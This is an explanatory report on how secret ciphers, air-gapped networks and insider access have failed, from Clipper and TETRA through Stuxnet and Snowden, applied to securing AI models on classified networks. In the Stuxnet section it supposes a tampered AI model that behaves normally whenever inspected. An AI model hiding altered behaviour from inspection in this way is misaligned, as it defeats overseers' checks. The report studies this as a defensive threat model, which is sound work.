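Neither method let anyone read another person's messages. In a reply preserved on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994), NIST maintained that the system had met its basic design objective of providing secure communication while still allowing lawful wiretaps. This defence was reasonable for telephone calls but much less so for email, where a criminal could wait 42 minutes.

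The government had kept the details of the checksum secret, but this did little to protect it. Blaze worked out its properties by experiment. He credited Ken Shirriff, an internet user, as apparently the first to suggest the weakness, in a public post in January 1994. A longer checksum would have stopped the search, but the 128 bits had no room for one, so a thorough repair probably meant re-engineering many parts of the system. Frankel and Yung reported further attacks on the actual Clipper design in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

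The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first analysis the next day in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), and within about a week they had broken a slightly altered version of the cipher. Skipjack uses 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits. If three particular XORs are removed, a personal computer can recover the key in seconds.

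The real cipher was much harder to break. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on a 31-round version, first presented in 1999. The attack uses pairs of inputs whose difference can never turn into certain other differences after 24 rounds. An attacker partly decrypts many pairs with guessed keys and rejects any guess that leads to one of these impossible differences. With enough pairs, only the right key remains.

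The attack needed at least 2^34 messages of the attacker's choosing (about 17 billion) and 2^78 steps, so it was only slightly faster than trying all 2^80 possible keys. It also didn't carry over directly to the full 32 rounds. But one round is a thin margin, and the fragile variant suggests that a small design error could have ruined the cipher. Still, five years after the NSA and its invited reviewers had vouched for Skipjack, some of the world's best cryptographers had the full design and could not break it.

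Closed review had worked for the cipher, but an outsider with a few sample cards had defeated the police access that the scheme was created to provide. A buyer who relied on the 1993 report to judge all of Clipper would have been wrong about the police access, which the reviewers had not yet assessed.

### TETRA

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), a European police radio standard, had a much worse result. It dates from 1995 and is used in more than 100 countries by police forces, armies, railways and power companies. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which created it, published most of the standard but gave the ciphers only to approved organisations that signed nondisclosure agreements.

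Researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue extracted three of TETRA's four original ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. As Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) explain in *All cops are broadcasting*, they used a flaw in the radio's software to run their own code on it. The ciphers were in an encrypted module, so they worked out its key by measuring tiny differences in how long the chip took to decrypt data. They told the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre in December 2021 and published in August 2023, after manufacturers had time to prepare fixes.

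The researchers reported five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One was in TEA1, the cipher for general use, which many infrastructure operators rely on. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits. An eavesdropper with a single consumer graphics card could try every 32-bit value in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years. Skipjack and TEA1 both had 80-bit keys on paper, and a customer who could not see inside them had no way to tell that only Skipjack used all 80 bits.

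The other critical flaw affected every TETRA cipher. A radio scrambles each message with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the time, and it gets the time from base stations' unauthenticated broadcasts. An attacker who imitates a base station can set a radio's clock back so that it reuses an old stream, and can then work out the contents of earlier messages. Meijer and colleagues made this work in a laboratory, but they did not try to drown out a real network's signal, which an attacker would have to do.

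The researchers also found that they could recover the identities of radios on a network after about 16 seconds of computation, and that under some conditions a false base station could get a radio to accept a session key of all zeros.

Outsiders had published none of this in more than two decades, but some people already knew about the weakness in TEA1. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained the cipher from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but did not intend to publish it. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, an ETSI spokeswoman confirmed that the manufacturers knew too, and Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, explained that the designers had shortened the key so that radios could meet export rules. The cipher's reviewers had not overlooked the weakness. Secrecy kept it from customers,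 but Meijer and colleagues point out that foreign intelligence services probably already had the specification.

The remaining flaws are harder to attribute to secrecy. Murgatroyd said that ETSI had not known about three of them, and that they were in the published protocol, not the secret ciphers. Meijer and colleagues agree that someone could have found the clock flaw in public documents, but say that the flaws in identity protection and authentication became apparent only once they had the secret algorithms. They also suspect that the closed ciphers discouraged researchers from looking at TETRA at all, though they call this speculation.

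Murgatroyd told Zero Day that he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but agreed with the interviewer that an intelligence agency would not announce one. Someone who records TEA1 traffic and decrypts it elsewhere never interacts with the network, so the operator would have nothing to detect.

Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2, the TETRA cipher that European emergency services use. In TEA3, the version for emergency services elsewhere, they noticed an irregular substitution table that looked like a mistake or a deliberate trap. British government cryptographers assured Murgatroyd that it did no harm, but the interviewer pointed out that they might have their own reasons for saying so.

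Nine academic cryptographers later checked the British verdict. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, by Alich, Askeland and colleagues, showed that the part of TEA3 that processes the key splits into two 40-bit halves, so its output repeats far sooner than it should. This would have allowed an attack on about three-quarters of keys if another input, which changes from message to message, had been 32 bits long instead of 29. The researchers could not turn the flaw into a practical attack. *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (Tezcan and Leander, 2025) estimated that trying every key would take 1.36 million high-end graphics cards a year. The British verdict has held up so far, but TETRA's users had to take it on trust until outsiders could check it.

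Repairs were slow and partial. Manufacturers could update radios to reject suspicious clock changes, but according to Meijer and colleagues, a network stays vulnerable until its last radio has the update. Nobody can strengthen TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing equipment, so its users must switch to a different cipher or add another layer of encryption.

ETSI had introduced three new ciphers in 2022 and at first kept them secret too, which Murgatroyd attributed to strong recommendations from governments. After the publicity, ETSI (2023) announced in November that its committee had agreed to publish all the ciphers, because public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before equipment is in wide use. Once the designs were public, Alich and colleagues pointed out that TEA7, one of the new ciphers, takes a 192-bit key but gives only 56 bits of protection against an attacker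 who tries every key.

Both Murgatroyd and the Midnight Blue team had recommended end-to-end encryption, an extra layer between sender and recipient, for users who needed more security. Meijer and colleagues had warned that they could not vouch for the available products because these were also secret. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reported that the team presented new findings at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The Stack counted six new vulnerabilities, four of them critical. According to the reporting in Schneier on Security's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, at least one version of the extra layer that ETSI had endorsed had a weakness similar to TEA1's. The version in a Sepura radio compressed a 128-bit key to 56 bits, so anyone who bought it to make up for TEA1 was adding a second secretly weakened cipher. It is not clear who uses this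 version or whether they know about the problem.

Alich and colleagues cite two older mobile phone ciphers, A5/1 and GEA-1, that were secret and turned out to be weak, like TETRA's. But ETSI standardised those too, and they say the designers arguably weakened them on purpose. The three cases are good evidence that secrecy can hide a deliberate weakness for decades, but weaker evidence that honest designers make more mistakes when they work in secret. Skipjack is evidence against that second claim.

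### HAWK and the limits of open review

Public ciphers can have serious flaws that experts miss for years. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers entered it in a NIST competition for signatures that resist attacks by quantum computers. Experts had two years to attack the complete design, and it survived two rounds of review.

Then Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For HAWK's smallest key size, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger sizes remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would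 have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would have removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Human experts had already proved that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack if somebody could find it efficiently, but nobody had established whether that was possible. One of the AI agents working on the problem dismissed the idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it.

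Anthropic presents the result as evidence that the review process worked. The company has an interest in a flattering account of its model, but the timing supports its claim. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers lost a candidate but no users were harmed, whereas TETRA's flaws became public when millions of radios were already in service. Still, two years of open review had not found the attack, and a hostile government with the same tool could have found it first and waited for the world to adopt HAWK.

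AES, an older public cipher, resisted attack better. Mythos Preview also made the best previous attack of its type on AES 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack works only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and remains completely impractical. AES has been the American encryption standard since 2001 and has had 25 years of intense public study, far more than HAWK.

Anthropic expects AI models to find flaws in many other ciphers that have had too little scrutiny. An agency could test its secret ciphers this way for about what the HAWK attack cost, but it would still need cleared cryptographers to check the results. The model found its AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. A foreign service with a stolen copy of the design could run the same tests at the same cost, so an agency can no longer count on a long delay before someone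 exploits the flaws in a stolen cipher.

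## Intrusions into classified and isolated networks

An attacker who knows a system's design still has to reach the system. Governments keep classified networks off the internet largely to keep attackers out, and few successful intrusions are publicly known. Apart from insiders such as Edward Snowden, who already had access, the known intruders mostly got in through USB drives that authorised people carried across the air gap during ordinary work.

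### Agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee

In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, declassified the incident two years later. Lynn wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that somebody at a base in the Middle East had put an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The worm copied itself onto a network run by Central Command, which directs US forces in the region, and spread unnoticed on both classified and unclassified systems.

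According to a Pentagon news release, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, the worm reached the classified network when someone used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified one. Many officers in the field relied on such drives to download combat imagery and share reports, according to Washington Post coverage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011). Their routine work therefore moved data between networks that were officially separate.

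*Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace* (Chesney, 2011) notes that NSA analysts found the worm, later known as agent.btz, on both of the main classified networks: SIPRNet, which carries information up to Secret, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the first sign was a signal from deep inside the classified network, where the worm was "beaconing", or trying to send coded messages back to its creator. Lynn did not say how long the worm had been there when it was detected.

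It is also unclear what the military lost. Lynn wrote only that the worm had created a foothold from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. A beacon sent from a network with no route to the internet should not reach anyone, so the worm's makers probably had to wait for an infected drive to carry data back out. The network's isolation may have limited any theft, even though it failed to keep the worm out.

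*Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the repair, which the Pentagon called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. Commanders banned thumb drives, which angered the officers who depended on them, and later lifted part of the ban. The incident also led the defence secretary to order the creation of Cyber Command, the headquarters that now defends military networks. Dawn reported that Anup Ghosh, a former Pentagon computer scientist, told reporters in 2011 that the worm's configuration made it likely to remain a threat.

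Lynn is a good source for the intrusion itself, because he had access to the facts and the admission embarrassed his own department. He is a weaker source for its significance, because he was using the case to argue for a new strategy and for Cyber Command. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the troops who had worked to contain the worm told Shachtman that they found this hard to support. The worm was a variant of a relatively harmless one that had been around for three years. Unnamed people told the reporters whose story ran in Dawn that Russia was the top suspect, but did not explain why.

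The worm's simplicity makes the case more troubling for defenders of classified networks. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn told reporters, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). He also said that before the incident "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". This is one official's recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence that owners of secret systems overestimate how safe those systems are.

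### Stuxnet and sabotage across an air gap

Agent.btz had to send data out of the network to be useful to a spy, but malware built for sabotage doesn't need to. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Siemens industrial controllers ran thousands of centrifuges on a network with no internet connection.

Engineers at the security company Symantec analysed Stuxnet and published a dossier on it in 2011. They traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers had infected from June 2009 onwards, presumably expecting somebody to carry the worm from there to the plant. Stuxnet spread partly on USB drives and used four zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. One of these allowed the worm to run as soon as a user viewed the contents of an infected drive.

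Stuxnet did little on most computers except spread. When it found the Siemens programming software, it checked whether the attached controllers ran equipment that matched its target. If they did, it sped the motors up far above normal at some times and slowed them almost to a standstill at others. It also hid the altered program from engineers who inspected the controller. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, found that another part of the worm played back recordings of normal sensor readings while it interfered with the centrifuges, so the operators' screens would have shown nothing wrong.

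The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated from international inspectors' reports that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's president admitted only that it had caused problems in a limited number of them. A small Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond the plant. Symantec later found a version that was circulating by 2007, so the operation probably went unrecognised for about three years.

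The evidence for how Stuxnet worked is better than for any other case here, because independent analysts had the code and could check one another's work. The evidence on who delivered it is weaker. Citing anonymous intelligence sources, the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by the Dutch helped get an early version into the plant. The United States and Israel are widely believed to be responsible for the operation, but neither has acknowledged it.

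Stuxnet is arguably the more important precedent for an AI model on an isolated network. Stealing model weights requires getting a very large file out, while corrupting the model takes only one successful delivery, and agencies regularly bring in new models and updates. A tampered model could also behave normally whenever anyone inspected it, much as the controllers at Natanz appeared to.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

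In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET surveyed known malware that, like Stuxnet and agent.btz, attacks isolated computers. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) defines such malware as tools that set up a hidden offline channel between an isolated computer and the attacker, and ESET's researchers counted only those. This excludes the many ordinary viruses that reach isolated machines by accident and never send anything back.

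SecurityWeek reported that ESET had found 17 such toolkits from a 15-year period. All of them targeted Windows and used USB drives, although academic researchers have shown that malware can also leak data from an isolated computer through fan noise or a flickering light. Four had appeared in 2020 alone, which could mean that attackers were becoming more interested in isolated networks or that researchers were getting better at finding their tools.

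A typical theft from an isolated network takes several trips with a USB drive. The attacker first infects an internet-connected computer in the same organisation and waits for somebody to plug in a drive. The malware copies itself onto the drive, often with a disguised shortcut file or a file that makes Windows run a program automatically. When an employee takes the drive to the isolated network, the malware installs itself, searches for documents and hides copies on the drive. When someone next plugs the drive into the connected computer, the malware sends the documents out and collects new instructions. Security clearances do not prevent this, because the employee is loyal and does not know what the drive is carrying.

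This channel is slow, so it works better for stealing small files than large ones. A few hundred documents fit on any drive. The weights of a leading AI model may take up a terabyte or more, so a thief would need a large drive or many trips, and a defender would have more chances to notice. An attacker who wants the questions analysts typed into the model would need very little space.

TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports ESET's finding that a group it calls GoldenJackal stole data from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions, again with USB drives. ESET's own account, from October 2024, places the earlier attacks at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and the later ones at a European government organisation between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET did not identify the government behind the group. The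 attackers built one set of tools for this purpose and largely replaced it within a few years, which suggests that they had money and expected the method to keep working.

ESET sells software that blocks some of these attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its conclusion is moderate. Dorais-Joncas, one of the researchers, said in a statement from ESET that a full air gap gives extra protection but is "not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and careless employees. All the known toolkits depend on removable drives, so an organisation that blocks those drives, or sends every file through a separate inspection station, would stop much of the activity researchers have seen. It would also face the kind of inconvenience that made the US ban unpopular with officers in the field.

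### The maintenance route

Isolated systems also need repairs and updates, which may require outside help. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The rules required people with access to data on these systems to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had American workers with security clearances, called digital escorts, act as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

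When something needed fixing, an engineer abroad opened a request and an escort in the United States took it up. The engineer sent the escort commands, and the escort entered them into the government system. This protected the system only if the escort could recognise a harmful command, and many could not. ProPublica found that some escorts were former military personnel with little programming experience who earned not much more than the minimum wage. One escort said they trusted that the engineers' work was not malicious but had no real way to tell.

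The arrangement covered data at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are for sensitive but unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations. Information classified as Secret belongs at Impact Level 6, on separate infrastructure. The reporting exposed an opportunity for an attack but did not identify an intrusion.

Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the programme had exposed the department to unacceptable risk, and ordered an outside audit. In a security plan submitted to the Pentagon, which ProPublica obtained, Microsoft mentioned escorted access but not that any of the engineers were in China. ProPublica's reporting is a strong source because the reporters had documents and named former insiders, and Microsoft changed its practice instead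 of denying the account.

This weakness required no technical failure. The escorts had clearances and followed the procedure, and officials had approved the system based on paperwork that left out what an outsider would probably have asked about first. A similar gap in expertise could arise with a commercial AI model on a classified network. The supplier's engineers will usually understand the model far better than the cleared staff who watch them install an update, even if every engineer is a citizen with a clearance.

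### Breaches outside the classified networks in 2026

Several US security agencies disclosed intrusions in the second half of 2026, all apparently into unclassified systems, which are less protected. These intrusions offer a rough comparison with the classified systems.

The largest intrusion by number of victims was at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps more than 60 million personnel records for the Pentagon. A flaw in a file-sharing system let a small number of unauthorised users open files for about nine months, from October 2025 until staff discovered the intrusion on 16 July 2026, according to letters to victims quoted in *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (Markovic, 2026). The files were unencrypted and included Social Security numbers and military job specialties.

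ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026) cites a defence official who said the breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. The centre fixed the flaw once it was discovered and gave the victims a year of free credit monitoring. It has not disclosed who the intruders were or whether they copied the files. Officials did not give the system's classification, but agencies normally treat this kind of personnel data as sensitive but unclassified. Even so, a list of who does which job would help a foreign intelligence service choose which people in classified work to approach.

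Hackers went undetected for a comparable time in Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Staff found the intrusion during upgrade work in about October or November, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). The hackers had entered in early 2026, so they probably had access for at least six months. One source told Reuters that they had used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the rest of the cloud system, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach US Air Force's Cloud One platform, Reuters reports* (2026).

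Anonymous officials disagreed about how serious the intrusion was. A person who spoke to Reuters called it "a big deal". Another, quoted in an Associated Press story that The Intelligencer published as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), called it a minor nuisance that had affected no classified or mission-critical systems. Reuters could not determine whether the hackers had taken any data.

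In November the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, found that hackers had entered a shared, unclassified system for analysing news, satellite imagery and other open sources. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the hack "did not involve our classified networks or classified information". Officials at both agencies separately said that classified systems were unaffected, according to *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (Inquisitr, 2026). When Backus and Miller wrote *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* (2026), it was still unclear who was responsible, how they got in and how much was exposed, though other agencies' information was also thought to be at risk.

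This is some evidence that separation works. The hackers had broken into a network that intelligence analysts use, about as good a starting point as an outsider could hope for, but the damage apparently did not reach classified networks. This is also to be expected, because a system for reading the open internet has to connect to it, while a classified network does not.

But the evidence is modest, because nobody has said whether the hackers tried to go further, and officials can only report what they know. Suppose officials would say "no classified systems affected" 95% of the time when that was true, and 50% of the time when it was false, because they had not noticed the breach or did not want to admit it. Someone who was already 90% sure that no classified systems were affected should then be about 94% sure after the statement. These percentages are guesses, but the statement would be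 strong evidence only if officials would rarely make it when it was false.

The breach did some harm without reaching anything classified. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that anyone who can see what analysts search for learns about US intelligence priorities and blind spots. The questions logged by an AI assistant on an unclassified network would reveal the same kind of information, probably in more detail.

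### Why the cases cannot give a breach rate

These cases are not enough to judge how safe classified networks are, because two kinds of event are missing from the public record. That gap limits what can be concluded from the small number of publicly known intrusions, or from the crude worm that got into two classified networks at once.

Some intrusions never become public because defenders miss them, misread them or keep them quiet. In May 2026, monitors at the Department of Homeland Security picked up suspicious activity on an information-sharing network and twice dismissed it as a false alarm before confirming a breach (DiMolfetta, *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, 2026). Lynn thought that some intrusions would "inevitably evade detection" at the boundary of military networks.

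Tools for crossing air gaps can go undisclosed for years. The oldest known one, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but researchers first described it publicly in 2014, according to SecurityWeek. A count of such tools in 2010 would not have included it, and today's counts presumably omit some tools now in use for the same reason.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a government with 100 classified networks that discloses two intrusions in ten years, or two in 1,000 network-years. The implied rate depends almost entirely on two numbers that the public doesn't have:

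| Share of intrusions noticed | Share of noticed intrusions disclosed | Actual intrusions implied | Yearly rate per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 20 | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 200 | 20% |

The same two headlines fit a network that suffers a breach once in 500 years and one that suffers a breach every five years.

Quiet defensive successes are also missing from the public record. A foreign service may study a classified network, fail to learn its layout and give up, or may never try because it expects to fail. Outsiders cannot count these cases, and the defenders themselves may never know about them. Lynn wrote that US military and civilian networks faced thousands of probes and millions of scans every day, but most of these are automated searches of internet-facing machines and give little idea of how many serious attempts anyone makes on a classified network.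 Without a count of the failures, nobody can work out what fraction of attempts succeed or how much secrecy contributes to the defence.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Stuxnet came to light because it spread far beyond its target. Agent.btz was detected because it beaconed, and Lynn then chose to declassify the case. Antivirus companies can study only the malware that reaches their customers or that somebody sends them, so a tool that stayed inside a secret network would rarely appear in a survey like ESET's. All 17 toolkits in that survey used USB drives, which probably reflects a real preference among attackers, but attacks through tampered hardware or a bribed technician would be much less likely to leave malware for a company to study. The detection times, including the nine-month figure, are biased as well, because they cover only intrusions that somebody found.

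The known cases still refute the claim that outsiders cannot get into classified or air-gapped networks, since one well-documented exception is enough. They also reveal routes that an agency can close. To estimate how many intrusions it has missed, an agency has to test its own monitoring. It can have a red team break in, say, 20 times and count how many of those intrusions its monitors catch. If they catch five, the agency should suspect that it has missed about three real intrusions for every one it has found, and more if foreign spies are stealthier than its testers.

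## Disclosures by insiders, and how long secrets last

Monitoring for intruders does little against insiders, who already have access inside the air gap, a clearance, and often a plausible reason to open the files. Known cases of insider disclosure are also the best evidence of how long a government can expect to keep a secret from people who want it.

### The atomic spies and Venona

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that Harry Truman learned what it was making only after he became president in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had been giving nuclear secrets to Soviet intelligence for more than three years, first in Britain and later at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945 he described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier, a month before its first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos,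 separately gave the Soviets overlapping information, so their scientists could check one account against the other.

The project's security staff believed they had prevented this. According to its internal history, written in 1944, agents had detected espionage attempts, but quick action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) reports that this page stayed classified for decades, until someone noticed that it was missing from the published history. The staff had worked hard to catch spies, and one agent spent more than two years undercover as a hotel clerk. They caught some and took that as a sign that they had caught the important ones.

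Secrecy apparently kept Germany and Japan from learning much about the atomic bomb, but it failed against the Soviet Union, an ally that had sympathisers among the scientists.

American codebreakers discovered some of the damage through Venona, a secret programme that began in 1943 and decrypted telegrams between Soviet intelligence officers. The Soviets had encrypted the telegrams with one-time pads, which nobody can break if each page of key is used only once, but they had issued some pages twice. The decrypted messages helped identify Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. They also pointed to Hall, whom prosecutors never charged.

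The Soviets knew about the Venona programme by the late 1940s. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, was a Soviet agent. The US government did not release the messages until 1995, and Americans spent decades arguing about whether Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, had been a Soviet spy. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* concludes that officials had no valid security reason to withhold the Venona evidence about him. They could have argued that Moscow did not know exactly which messages they had read, but that is a weak reason for withholding the messages for more than 40 years.

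Truman received some information from Venona, although Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later inferred from declassified records that officials had kept the programme even from him. Even so, secrecy was still keeping Venona from the American public and much of the government after it had largely stopped keeping it from the Soviets.

Moynihan chaired the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), whose members included the former CIA director John Deutch. The commission found that leaks had become "almost routine" and that neither the public nor government staff trusted the classification system, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997). It recommended having fewer secrets, arguing that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall". It proposed that classification lapse after 10 years unless an agency certified that the information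 still needed protection, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. To keep information classified beyond 30 years, an agency would have to show that disclosure would cause demonstrable harm. Congress did not pass these limits, and the default limit today is 25 years.

The commission's main argument was that if officials mark too many things secret, staff stop taking the label seriously and more people need clearances to do ordinary work. This is plausible, but it was the judgement of experienced people who had not measured it.

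### Five losses from computer systems

When the United States designed its classification system, clerks typed secrets on paper, locked them in safes and numbered the copies of the most sensitive ones. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, points out in a 2015 commentary, *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy*, that officials could then track who had access to each secret, and that one or two leaks did not necessarily affect everything else. Now that secrets are kept on computer networks, one person can copy an archive in an afternoon.

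Chelsea Manning, a junior US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had access to SIPRNet and JWICS, the networks that agent.btz had reached in 2008. In early 2010 she copied more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and gave them to the publisher WikiLeaks. Commanders had banned thumb drives because of agent.btz, but her workstation could still write to CDs, and no alarm went off when she downloaded the cables in bulk. The Army did not detect the copying. It arrested her that May, about five months after she began, because she had confided in a hacker she met online and he reported her.

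Edward Snowden had broader access as a contractor who administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. He could move around the network and copy files without looking out of place. Reuters reported that his site had not yet installed the agency's newer software for detecting insider threats. The NSA also let administrators copy sensitive data alone, and began requiring a second person only after he had left. The House intelligence committee dated the start of his mass downloading to July 2012, about 11 months before newspapers published the first of the documents in June 2013.

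The CIA's loss is the best documented, because the agency investigated itself and part of its report became public. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing descriptions of the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Seven months later, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had stolen the material in the spring of 2016 from the network where staff developed the tools.

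Users of that network shared administrator passwords. The agency had no effective controls on removable media, did not monitor users' activity, and let them see old data indefinitely. It did not compartment most of its sensitive cyber weapons, so a user who could reach one could generally reach others. The network kept so few records that the task force could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

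Officials had certified and accredited this network, and it complied with all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force blamed a culture that put building weapons ahead of securing them. It also admitted that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The same, it said, was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers its operational units run for themselves. An agency has little reason to exaggerate a failure like this in a document meant for its own leaders. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, explains that the public has the report only because prosecutors used it in court, after which Senator Wyden obtained a redacted copy.

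A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for stealing the agency's "Vault Seven" hacking tools and for other crimes. According to trial evidence relayed in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools Due to Its Own Lousy Security*, Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his workstation and copied a months-old backup file.

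The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the network's folder of finished tools, partly because the folder was better protected and partly because its several terabytes were harder to get out. Size also helps to protect model weights, but size alone would not have stopped someone who could carry out drives for weeks with nobody watching.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA online. Nobody has publicly established who took the tools, what access that person had or which safeguard failed. The first files dated from 2013 or earlier, so the NSA may have lost them three years before they appeared. Investigators soon found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge amount of classified material over about 20 years, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group.

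In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May hackers whom the US government later identified as North Korean used the exploit in WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded a ransom. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Herr and Schneier (2017) observed in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that when an intelligence agency keeps a flaw to itself, others can also use it until it is patched. By keeping this flaw secret, the NSA had also left American computers exposed.

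Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. He used the job's Top Secret clearance to read reports unrelated to his work. He began sharing their contents in online chat groups in early 2022, first by typing them out and later by photographing printed pages. The Air Force's inspector general found that nobody monitored print jobs at the unit, and that some supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and failed to report it properly. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, more than a year after the leaks began, and by then the photographs had spread across the internet.

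In each of the four cases with a known culprit, the agency learned of the loss from someone outside the agency. The four culprits either wanted an audience or did not mind having one. Spies who report quietly to a foreign government avoid this kind of discovery, and some have gone undetected for far longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for about 22 years.

### A model of how quickly secrets leak

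The number of people with security clearances has fallen since Edward Snowden's disclosures. It peaked at 5.1 million in the 2013 fiscal year and was slightly above 4 million in 2016, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The latest official count is about 3.7 million. Only a small fraction of these people have access to any given secret, so an estimate of how long that secret will last should start with the smaller number.

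The physicist David Grimes proposed a formula for this, although he was interested in conspiracy theories and not in classified systems. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing, for example, could have stayed hidden. Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each has a small probability *p* of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently of one another. The probability that the secret is out after *t* years is then

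*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

He estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance (Snowden) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
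| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

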